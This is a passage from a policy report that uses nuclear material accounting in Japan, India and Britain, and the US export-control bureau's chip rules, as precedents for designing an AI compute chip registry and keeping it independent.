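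In 2001 the Science and Technology Agency became part of the education and science ministry, MEXT. *Japan's Activities for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (Suehiro, 2011), a set of slides for a talk, lists its author as director of the Japan Safeguards Office, which was then still in MEXT. MEXT also oversaw the institute that ran the experimental Monju reactor and the Tokai reprocessing plant, which separated plutonium from used fuel. So the ministry that kept the plutonium accounts was also responsible for some of the plants that produced and used the plutonium.

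The arrangement faced a serious test in 2003, when the government announced that Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculated, a gap of about 3 percent of the total. Within a few months officials revised the gap to 59 kilograms, explaining that the original estimates were too high, that some plutonium had gone out with the waste, and that some had decayed. The IAEA found no sign of diversion, but even the revised gap was enough for seven bombs by its standard of eight kilograms each.

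MEXT disclosed an embarrassing gap in the plutonium accounts of a plant it was responsible for, which is some evidence that a promoter can keep honest accounts. But the IAEA was measuring the same plutonium, so concealing the gap would have been risky. A ministry that found a gap in the accounts of its own supercomputing center would face no such outside check.

The safeguards work moved to the NRA in April 2013, about seven months after the agency opened. The Japan Safeguards Office kept its name and became part of the NRA's secretariat. The move is a weaker precedent than it seems for separating record-keeping from promotion, because nobody had blamed Fukushima on bad nuclear material accounts. The act's purpose clause also cites the harm done by dividing nuclear policy among ministries, and lawmakers seem to have moved the accounts mainly because they wanted all nuclear regulation in one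 place.

The government has always delegated some of the counting. The Nuclear Material Control Center, founded in 1972, is a "designated organization", meaning that the law lets it carry out inspections and process accounting data on the government's behalf. It checks operators' records for accuracy, completeness and coherence, and it analyzes small samples of nuclear material and compares the results statistically with what operators reported. The NRA keeps the legal authority, including the power to license anyone who handles the material.

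The Nuclear Material Control Center has 160 staff and spends about $30 million a year, according to its *Human and Financial Resources*. The authorities the IAEA surveyed have only a handful of people each, but Japan needs more because it has plants that handle plutonium in bulk. A chip registry would need staff like the Center's 30 qualified inspectors and the 15 people who process information, but not its 40 chemical analysts.

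The center is probably the part of the Japanese system most worth copying. It kept doing the same work while responsibility for safeguards passed from the science agency to MEXT and then to the NRA. A government that isn't sure where to put its chip registry could set up a similar technical body first and change its supervisor later, without losing the staff who know how to count chips.

### How well the separation held

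After Fukushima, the reactor safety law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. In May 2023 the Diet moved the limit into the law on the electricity business, which METI administers, so METI now approves extensions. Operators can also exclude time that a reactor spent idle because of safety reviews or court orders, so a reactor can run more than 60 years after it first started.

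The NRA's commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change was based on neither new scientific knowledge nor concern for safety, and that a longer safety review would now give a reactor more years of operation at the end of its life. An anti-nuclear group had already revealed that NRA officials met METI officials privately at least seven times in 2022 to discuss the subject, beginning before the commissioners had taken it up. The ban on transfers did not prevent these meetings, but a duty to log every contact with the promoter might have.

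The majority had a reasonable defense. The NRA had said in 2020 that how long the country should use its reactors was a policy question, and it kept the power that matters most for safety. From a reactor's 30th year onward, the operator needs the NRA's approval for a plan to manage aging and must renew it at least every ten years, so METI cannot make an unsafe reactor run. Even so, eleven years after the reform, METI, which promotes nuclear power, had regained a decision that the Diet had deliberately given to the NRA.

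The Hamaoka case shows a different weakness. The plant has been idle since 2011, and Chubu Electric needed the NRA to approve its estimate of the strongest earthquake the plant might face. The company said it ran 20 simulations of ground shaking and used the one closest to the average. In January 2026 it disclosed that it might not have followed this method. In some cases staff seem to have run many sets of 20 and chosen a set they liked. In others they seem to have picked the result first and then assembled 19 more that made it look average.

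The NRA had broadly accepted the earthquake estimate in 2023. It started asking questions after a tip from an outsider in February 2025, and it halted the review once the company admitted the manipulation. Its chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct fabrication. Independence seems to have helped here, since the NRA stopped the review even though the government wanted reactors back in operation. It had not helped the NRA discover the manipulation, because its staff had looked at the simulations the company selected.

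A chip inspector who lets the operator choose which racks to count would be just as easy to fool, whichever ministry employed them. The registry's keeper should choose the racks itself, ask for the raw logs behind any summary, and protect people who report false returns.

### India's board under the atomic energy establishment

India's government created the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983 by executive order rather than by statute. The board used powers the government delegated to it and reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, which sets nuclear policy. The commission's chair is also the top civil servant in the Department of Atomic Energy, which owns the company that runs the country's nuclear power plants. The regulator therefore reported to a body led by the same official who was responsible for promoting nuclear power and supervising its main operator.

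In 2012 the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, criticized this arrangement in a report on the board. The board could not make its own rules and had no say over penalties. The maximum fine was 500 rupees, then about $9. The board had also never produced the radiation safety policy its founding order called for.

The auditor's most useful finding for a compute registry concerned X-ray machines. India had 57,443 medical X-ray facilities, and the board had registered 5,270 of them, leaving 91 percent operating outside its control. This was probably because the board lacked the staff and penalties to find tens of thousands of small owners, not because of the promoters, who had little reason to protect X-ray clinics. A registry that covered clusters of 16 chips could have the same problem.

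The government had already introduced a bill in 2011 to replace the board with a statutory authority. The bill would also have limited the new authority's independence, by putting a council chaired by the prime minister above it and letting the government take it over in some circumstances. It lapsed when the lower house dissolved in 2014.

### What the SHANTI Act changed

Parliament finally gave the board a legal foundation in December 2025, in a law to open nuclear power to private companies. The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act replaced the 1962 atomic energy law and supports a target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains that a company now needs a license from the central government and, if its activity could expose people to radiation, a safety authorization from the board.

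The promoters still control appointments. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary*, the central government appoints the board's chair, one other full-time member and up to seven part-time members on the recommendation of a selection committee. The Atomic Energy Commission sets up that committee. The initial term is three years, compared with five in Japan, so a chair who wants to be reappointed must soon start thinking about the people who will decide.

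The Atomic Energy Commission also has a role in reviewing the board's orders. Anyone who objects to an order can ask a new advisory council to review it, and the commission's head chairs that council. The board's chair is also a member. Further appeals, however, go to the electricity tribunal, which is outside the atomic energy establishment.

The act left responsibility for nuclear material accounts largely unchanged. License holders must monitor and account for their own material, while the Department of Atomic Energy keeps the national accounts and deals with the IAEA. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its 2009 safeguards agreement covers only the facilities India chooses to list. No outside body checks the department's figures for everything else, even though the department has a stake in much of the material it counts.

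Sources disagree about when the act took effect. Norton Rose Fulbright gives December 21, 2025, while Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill* reported that it would take effect on a date the government would announce. Many details depend on rules and regulations released in draft in August 2026. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Public Consultation on Draft SHANTI Rules and Draft SHANTI Regulations* (2026) asked for comments on both drafts to be sent to the department rather than the board by September 4.

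### The case for the Indian arrangement

The government argues that the board's new legal force is what counts. *No Compromise on Nuclear Safety Everything Clear in the Bill* (2026), in the government magazine New India Samachar, stresses that the board can inspect any nuclear plant and shut it down immediately if it falls short of safety standards. These are real powers, and before the act the board had them only by delegation. The double approval also prevents the department from issuing a license over the board's objection.

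There is also a practical argument for placing the board under the department. For decades, nearly everyone in India who knew how to design or run a reactor worked for the department or one of its institutes. Without them, the board would have struggled to ask good questions, and Japan's experience suggests that a regulator with less expertise than the industry comes to rely on the industry's reasoning. Allowing private companies to own reactors may even make the arrangement safer in one respect, because the department has less reason to protect a private competitor than its own company.

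These arguments explain why the board needs strong powers and staff from the department, but not why the Atomic Energy Commission has to set up the selection committee. Parliament could have given that job to a panel of judges, legislators and scientists, and the board could still have included nuclear engineers. In 2015 an IAEA review team recommended that India write the board's independence into law, which the SHANTI Act did only in part.

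E.A.S. Sarma, formerly the top civil servant in the power ministry, and other petitioners challenged the act in February 2026. The Supreme Court of India's *Office Report of Fresh Case* (2026) lists their requests, which include an independent process for choosing and removing board members and a block on nuclear expansion involving private companies until India has a regulator that the executive doesn't control.

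### Testing a registry's independence

An assessment of whether a chip registry is really separate from AI promotion should start with who draws up the shortlist for its leadership, since the official who signs the appointment may have little choice left. The statute should bar former industry employees from serving for a set period after they leave the industry. Japan's government dropped its own waiting period within two years because nothing in the law stopped it.

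Registry staff who expect to return to the AI ministry have a reason to be lenient with the companies it favors. A ban on return like Japan's is a good remedy, provided the registry can offer a full career and the law also requires a record of meetings with the ministry.

A regulator's funding is harder to separate from the promoter's. The Japanese authority draws part of its budget from its own compartment of an energy account that also pays for METI's programs. The Indian board has traditionally received its money through the Department of Atomic Energy. An AI ministry that controlled a registry's budget could weaken inspections without altering any records, because cutting the travel money would mean inspectors visited fewer sites.

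The last check is who can overrule the registry's keeper, including on matters that look like policy. METI cannot declare a reactor safe, but it can now decide how many years the operator may plan to run it. Similarly, an AI ministry with no access to the registry's records might still be able to set the reporting threshold. If it raised the threshold from 16 H100s to 1,000, thousands of chips could disappear from the register without anyone making a false entry.

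## Britain builds a nuclear accounting authority after leaving Euratom

Britain created a national nuclear accounting authority in about three and a half years, which makes it the closest precedent for founding a registry body. Until the end of 2020, inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, checked the accounts of British nuclear sites. Britain's safeguards agreement was a three-way one with Euratom and the IAEA, so it would lapse when Britain left Euratom. In *The Office for Nuclear Regulation's Brexit preparedness* (2018), a transcript of a House of Lords EU Committee hearing, the official in charge of the replacement said Britain needed one because American law prohibits nuclear dealings with countries that have no safeguards arrangement, and Japan, Australia and Canada refuse such dealings as a matter of policy.

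### Why the nuclear regulator got the job

In 2017 the government asked the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to build the new system, according to ONR's *UK SSAC and safeguards post Brexit* (2020). ONR is an independent regulator that already oversaw safety and security at the same sites. It also had a training academy and a minor role in safeguards. ONR official Mina Golshan told the Lords that its inspectors could use information from their safety and security work that Euratom never had. For that reason, ONR didn't need to take over Euratom's monitoring equipment.

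These are practical reasons, and ONR's distance from the promoters of nuclear power may have been a by-product. ONR's sponsor in government was the Department for Work and Pensions, which had no stake in new reactors. But the energy ministry, then called the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), paid for the new system and wrote its rules.

The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018, which became law that June, made enforcing safeguards rules one of ONR's purposes and left the details to ministers. Ministers set out those details in the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019, after consulting ONR and getting the approval of both Houses of Parliament. A chip registry could set its reporting threshold by the same procedure. An AI ministry with a majority in parliament could still raise the threshold, but it would have to do so in public and override any objection from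 the registry's keeper.

The withdrawal agreement kept Euratom's rules in place during a transition period, and ONR took over at 11 p.m. on December 31, 2020 (ONR 2020). Its independence has since come under some pressure. In a policy paper on nuclear reform, the UK government says it is giving ONR a statutory objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals. This could influence how many inspections ONR considers worth the disruption, though it would not change how the accounts are calculated.

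### The powers, clause by clause

The table compares the main British powers with proposed equivalent rules for chips, which no country has enacted. The proposals define a large site as one with the capacity of at least 1,000 H100s and a small site as one with the capacity of 16 to 999. The nuclear deadlines include changes that the UK government announced in April in *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026). The amended regulations took effect in July, according to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026).

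| Power | British nuclear rule | Proposed rule for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a site | The operator declares a new facility once it decides to build. It sends the final design 200 days before construction and the as-built design 200 days before material arrives. It reports changes within 23 days. | Large sites declare when they contract for power or chips, and again 30 days before the first chips arrive. Small sites declare within 30 days of reaching 16 H100s. |
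| Accounting plan | The operator describes how it will track material and must follow the plan. If ONR approves part of the plan, the operator needs consent to change that part. | Large sites only. The plan covers how staff log serial numbers, who may edit the log and how they carry out a count. |
| Records | The operator keeps records for 30 years (five before 2026) and sends operating data within 14 days of a request. | The operator keeps records while a chip is on the register and for five years afterward, and answers requests within 14 days. |
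| Periodic reports | The operator reports changes within 15 days of each month's end, even if there were none. It counts its stock every calendar year and reports any discrepancy within 15 days. | Large sites do the same. Small sites report quarterly and count once a year. |
| Notice of transfers | The operator tells ONR 13 days before packing an export and 7 days before unpacking an import. | The sender gives 14 days' notice of any transfer of 16 H100s or more, at home or abroad. |
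| Inspection | Inspectors enter, examine and copy records, take measurements and attach seals. | Inspectors enter, count, scan serial numbers, seal racks and copy inventory, power and shipping records. They may not copy AI models or customers' data. |
| Offenses | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. | The same for individuals. Companies pay a fine tied to the value of the hardware. |
| Sending data abroad | ONR must give the IAEA whatever the safeguards agreement requires and answer its follow-up questions. | The keeper sends only the items that parliament has listed, and only to bodies it has named. |

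The 200-day periods would be too long for chips, because a data center can install new hardware within weeks of getting it. The shorter British deadlines are a better model, and the government set them by working backward from the treaty's deadlines. For example, Britain has 30 days to tell the IAEA about a design change. The government first proposed giving operators 15 of those days but settled on 23 after they objected, which leaves ONR one working week to check the form. Deadlines for chips should be set the same way if a treaty imposes one.

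The power to enter comes from the Energy Act 2013, under which ONR gives each trained inspector a "warrant", a standing authorization from the regulator rather than a judge's permission for a particular search. In other countries, the constitution may require a judge's permission as well. Golshan told the House of Lords EU Committee that the warrant also lets inspectors order improvements and prosecute.

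### How small is too small

Britain's rules on nuclear material have almost no lower limit. A university with a few grams of uranium is covered, though it may apply for lighter duties if it has less than one "effective kilogram". This unit weights material roughly by its usefulness for weapons. For plutonium it is simply the weight, and for uranium enriched to at least 1 percent the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

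Enrichment is the share of the uranium made up of the isotopes that fission most readily. One effective kilogram equals 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, a level typical of reactor fuel, but only about 1.2 kilograms enriched to 90 percent.

A chip registry needs a similar conversion to apply a threshold of 16 H100s to other chips. The obvious method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100. An owner of chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100 would have to register on reaching seven, which would count as 17.5 H100s. Manufacturers quote several speeds for the same chip, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so the keeper should publish an official conversion factor for each model.

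Two details of the British system would also help with small clusters. A small holder must apply for lighter duties and submit a list of its stock, and ONR can later withdraw the permission. A chip site that wanted the lighter duties in the table could apply the same way, which would put its claim to be small on record. British import and export rules also apply to the total a site exchanges with one country over twelve months, so an operator can't avoid giving notice by splitting a shipment. The chip rule should apply to total transfers to the same recipient in the same way.

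### When the owner, the landlord and the tenant differ

The 2019 regulations put nearly all the duties on the operator, defined as whoever sets up, runs, closes or decommissions the facility. The operator also names the owner on the declaration form, but the owner doesn't have to file anything. This works because one company normally controls everything on a nuclear site. In a rented data center, the landlord may control entry to the building, the tenant may control the racks, and a bank may own the chips.

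The tenant should file the returns and be liable for errors, since its staff can see and move the hardware. The landlord should have to admit inspectors and name every tenant that draws more than about 20 kilowatts, roughly what 16 H100s and their servers need. If the landlord can't identify a tenant, it should take on that tenant's duties. The chips' owner should report each sale, lease and repossession by serial number. Customers who only rent computing time remotely would have nothing to report, because they never handle the hardware.

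Suppose a bank leases 2,000 H100s to a start-up, which installs them in a landlord's data hall. The start-up files monthly reports until it goes bankrupt and the bank collects its chips. Under these rules, the bank would have to give 14 days' notice of the move, and the landlord's next return would show that the tenant had gone. The registry's keeper would learn of the move from two companies with different interests, even if the start-up had no staff left to report it.

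Chips also pass through resellers and shippers. The 2019 regulations required carriers to get a signed receipt when they handed over nuclear material, and brokers to keep details of their contracts for five years. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) recommended dropping both duties because other laws covered them. Other laws probably would not cover these duties for chips, and a chip registry would need resellers' records to trace missing chips.

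### Gaps in the list of offenses

British penalties are much heavier than the fines in Japan and India. An English court can impose an unlimited fine, but the maximum in the lower courts of Scotland and Northern Ireland is £20,000, less than the price of one H100 in 2025. That low maximum is the main reason to tie a chip company's fine to the value of its hardware.

The 2019 regulations list, by clause number, the duties that it is an offense to breach, but the drafters missed some. ONR could impose special accounting rules on a particular site, but breaking them was not an offense. The UK government called this an oversight and corrected it in 2026. The gap had done little harm, because ONR had not used the power by the time of the 2023 review. The list also left out the duty to install monitoring equipment when ONR asks for it, although tampering with the equipment was an offense. A registry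 bill should attach a penalty to every duty, including the duty to let inspectors in.

A chip registry would be making a mistake if it copied one of the 2026 changes. Nuclear operators no longer have to send a special report when they find more material than expected, partly because they already report such gains as incidents. An unexpected surplus of chips would suggest that someone had brought in hardware without registering it, so the registry's keeper would want to know at once.

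### What the system took to build

Parliament had doubts about the timetable. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that ONR would need another 20 inspectors and that each took five years to train, but Golshan put the training at 12 to 18 months. By July 2018 ONR had recruited its target of 14. At the end of that year it had 16 safeguards officers in training and four accountants, according to BEIS's *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019). By October 2020 it had 22 inspectors and accountants in post, a minister reported in a Department for Work and Pensions letter, *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2020).

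The IT system caused the most publicized delay. ONR missed its deadline for buying the software, and its risk register, obtained by Sky News, described the milestone as "irretrievably lost". ONR then hired a contractor that had built similar systems for other countries, and prepared to do the calculations by hand if the software failed. From January 2019, ONR processed operators' reports alongside Euratom so it could find errors while Euratom was still responsible for the accounts.

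According to the minister's letter, ONR was ready to meet Britain's international obligations by March 2019, the original exit date. The government had initially promised to match Euratom's standards on exit day, a harder target, but then gave ONR until the end of 2020. Because of the transition period, ONR also didn't have to work alone in the meantime.

Parliament criticised the ministry most harshly. Research Professional News' *Grave concern among MPs over lack of Brexit preparation at BEIS* (2018) reports that the Public Accounts Committee found the ministry had made "virtually no attempt to re-order its priorities" for Brexit. The National Audit Office's *Implementing the UK's exit from the European Union* called the ministry's Brexit portfolio one of the largest and most complex in government. In October 2020, the Lords committee that had questioned Golshan welcomed ONR's progress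 (WiredGov (2020)).

The cost is harder to determine. BEIS first estimated that setting up the system would cost £10 million, and later gave a figure of £28 million. It told Parliament that expected costs had not risen, because the second figure included running the system from April 2019 to December 2020. The final impact assessment put the net cost over ten years at £63 million, which would have bought fewer than 3,000 H100 chips in 2025.

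The assessment's estimate of the cost to businesses looks too low. It predicted a net direct cost of about £100,000 a year for all of them together, but most of the operators that gave DESNZ a figure said they had each spent £400,000 to £900,000 in two and a half years. Some of that may have been the fees that ONR began charging in 2022, which the assessment had not counted. Even so, a government planning a chip registry should ask data centers what their record-keeping would cost before it publishes an estimate.

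### How reliable operators' accounts were

Inspectors have found operators' accounting systems mostly sound. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2022* records 39 inspections, of which 35 received a green rating and four an amber one, meaning that the operator had to fix something. Most of the problems involved procedures, unreliable systems and staffing. In 2025, 18 inspections were rated green and two amber, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. About one inspection in ten found a significant gap in each year. ONR also assessed two accounting plans on paper in 2025 and rated both amber.

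These ratings are weaker evidence that the accounts are accurate. A green rating in 2025 meant that ONR took no formal action, which does not show that the material matched the books. ONR says it also checked more than a thousand accounting reports, with about 500,000 lines of data, and had operators resolve the errors it found. It does not say how many errors there were or how much material they involved, and a chip registry should publish the equivalent figures.

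ONR made about half as many inspections in 2025 as in 2022, although the number of small holders had grown from over 100 to over 130. The IAEA made 31 inspections in 2025 at four British facilities, more than ONR made in the whole country. The IAEA told ONR it was satisfied, but records at British sites still differ from the reports ONR sends to the IAEA. ONR attributes the differences to converting data from the domestic to the international format. Britain had kept Euratom-style forms for describing facilities as a temporary measure, and operators now have three years to switch to the IAEA's. Governments that expect to share chip data should agree on a format before they write their national forms.

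### Why chips would be harder

ONR had few places to monitor and knew where nearly all of them were. In 2025 Britain had 67 accounting areas at its main nuclear sites, plus the small holders of nuclear material. A compute registry with a threshold of 16 H100s would cover far more sites, many of them unknown to any regulator.

Nuclear operators also had good reasons to cooperate. They needed the new system to keep trading with the United States, and ONR, which would check their accounts, already regulated their safety. Most AI companies would gain nothing comparable from a registry, at least until a treaty or an export license depended on it. ONR's record is therefore little evidence of how its methods would work on an operator that wanted to hide something.

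A compute registry would differ most from nuclear accounting in its opening inventory. The 2019 regulations gave nuclear operators 15 days to send ONR a complete inventory, which they could do because they had kept accounts for Euratom for decades. Few governments have a similar record of chips, so the registry's keeper would have to reconstruct one from the sales records of manufacturers and resellers, then ask each buyer where the chips are now. Some buyers will have resold them or gone out of business. The first inventory would probably take a year or more, and a period in which owners could register old chips without penalty would make it more complete.

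## The US Commerce Department and its export control bureau

American proposals for a compute registry usually assign it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the Commerce Department. BIS licenses sales of sensitive technology to foreign buyers and investigates companies that sell without permission. It knows a fair amount about the AI chips that leave the country but very little about those that stay, even though the United States has more AI chips than any other country.

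### What BIS knows now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or purpose within one foreign country. A sale of 5,000 chips by a company in Texas to a company in Ohio is none of these, and BIS is normally not told about it.

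For chips abroad, BIS has several sources:

| Source | What BIS learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| License applications | Chip type, quantity, buyer and stated use | Sales that need no license, and whatever happens after approval |
| End-use checks | Whether the buyer is genuine and still has the goods | Most sites, because officers visit only a sample |
| Exporters' semiannual reports | Certain exports of listed goods | Reexports |
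| Exporters' own records | Details of each sale, for five years | Anything BIS doesn't ask to see |
| Chip factories' reports | Sales to newer customers who might divert chips | Sales to established customers |

The semiannual reports cover goods on a list that about 40 countries maintain under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control pact. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Special Reporting and Notification* does not require companies to include reexports, so the reports don't show where a chip goes after its first destination. The factory reports come from a January 2025 rule, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories to vet new customers and report the riskier transactions. This is the closest BIS has come to the factory ledger that Sastry and colleagues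 propose, but the vetting applies to new customers, and most AI chips go to established ones.

Only the end-use checks involve anyone looking at the chips. Before approving a license, BIS may send an officer to check whether the buyer is a real business with a use for the goods. After shipment, an officer may visit to see whether the goods are still there. These checks cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and require the host government's cooperation. In China, BIS arranges the visits through the commerce ministry.

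### The attempt to count clusters at home

The federal government has tried only once to make companies report the AI chips they hold inside the country. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed Commerce to collect reports on large training runs and large clusters, including the location and total computing power of each cluster.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the government to demand information, require reports and inspect premises. BIS already used it to survey defense suppliers. The penalty for refusing is weak, at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is about a third of the price of one H100 in 2025.

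BIS tried out its questions on some companies in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Companies would have reported every quarter on anything they had done in that quarter, or planned to do in the following six months, that crossed either of two thresholds:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

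The cluster threshold is equivalent to between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on arithmetic precision. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to have anything to report. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find sites of that size without help, so the rule would have recorded the clusters for which a registry was least necessary.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, asked BIS to go further. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommended a registry of all large clusters in the United States, including the individual chips in them. Data centers would report the model and number of their chips, and promptly report large additions. Chipmakers would report large purchases and verify the buyers' identities, and owners of large clusters would report chips they resold. The institute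 also wanted BIS to plan for checking the reports directly, perhaps with mechanisms on the chips that reveal their location.

The institute accepted the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second but noted that it was high. A cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations, enough to make a model reportable, in about 11 days. A cluster a tenth as powerful would take about 116 days, so a company could train a reportable model in four months on chips it never had to declare. The institute suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold. Reaching even that would take at least 5,000 H100s, hundreds of times the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues propose.

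### Why the rule disappeared

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and BIS never finished the rule. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the rest of the government, so the next president can withdraw it with a signature. Such an order cannot create new crimes or give an agency money. Critics had argued that a law meant for wartime production was a poor basis for permanent reporting on commercial software, and a company unwilling to report might have made the same argument in court.

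The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the power to collect them in place. A future president could tell BIS to resume collecting them under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, most of which would otherwise expire.

A registry is harder to restart than most regulation. A licensing office that closes for four years can reopen and process the next application, but a registry's keeper would have to trace every chip sold, moved or scrapped during the gap to get an accurate starting count. A domestic registry therefore needs a statute that sets out the duty to report, the penalties and the right to inspect, even if the threshold is left to a regulation.

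### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

BIS has moved much faster on data centers abroad, where it has statutory authority. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. In mid-November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict this, which took effect on November 19. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Export Control Reform Act allowed BIS to skip the usual public comment beforehand.

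The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips that the exporter knows are going to certain data centers, wherever they are. These are data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP):

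TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. A domestic registry could also use TPP to convert other chips into H100 equivalents, and BIS has years of experience applying it.

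Under the abandoned domestic rule, an American company could have held at least 60 times as many chips without telling BIS. The new rule is also harder to avoid by dividing a cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers count together if their operator networks them to share resources as a unified whole. The rule applies even when a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

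The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports on the shipments. BIS may therefore soon know more about American companies' chips in Malaysia than about their chips in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

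In other respects, BIS gave up information it could have collected. The new rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and BIS would have learned about many more purchases in countries it doesn't consider risky.

The new controls also depend on companies to investigate their customers' ownership and come forward, and BIS has no general list of foreign data centers to check them against. Malaysia's experience suggests that permits alone won't make up for this. Since July 2025 the country has required permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking whether chips imported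 by a company called Speedmatrix had later left lawfully. With an up-to-date register of chip stocks, the ministry could have started by counting the chips still in the country.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give BIS more information about chips after they leave the United States. As of December 5, 2026, it is not law, but it probably soon will be, because congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. This was his first signal of support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

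*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which may differ from the final text. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced chip that goes abroad. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a physical audit at the buyer's site or a signal from the chip that reveals its location. Companies would have to tell BIS when the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering.

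Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which would give an operator time to move chips before a predictable visit. She is right that this is a serious weakness, but Commerce could fix it by requiring audits at short notice in the regulations. She also objects to the deadlines. The first was 180 days in the original bill of May 2025, and stronger mechanisms might now take four years. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

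Her most important point for a registry is that the bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This provision is the closest any American bill has come to a compute registry. Congress could make the record mandatory by changing "may" to "shall".

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A later announcement by Nvidia supports Foster's account. On November 30 the company said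 it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia, the seller, would keep the count, and BIS would see it only when it asked.

None of this would cover a chip that stays in the United States. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate advanced chips, verified before a chip could connect. Such licenses would amount to a registry if they applied to American data centers. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a bill that two other members of Congress announced in June, which would make American cloud companies check whether certain foreign customers were using their data centers to train AI. The bill would produce records of customers rather than chips.

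### Promoting, taxing and policing the same sales

BIS belongs to a department whose main job is to help American business. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Commerce to set up a program to export complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications. Another part of Commerce runs the program, but its head and the head of BIS both report to the commerce secretary. The Energy Department's nuclear ledger is in a similar position, but the NRC provides an outside check that BIS lacks.

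The government also takes a share of the money from some chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales there in exchange for export licenses. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China a faster chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications, so in January 2026 the government imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. That same week the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had presumed it would refuse applications for these sales, began reviewing them case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

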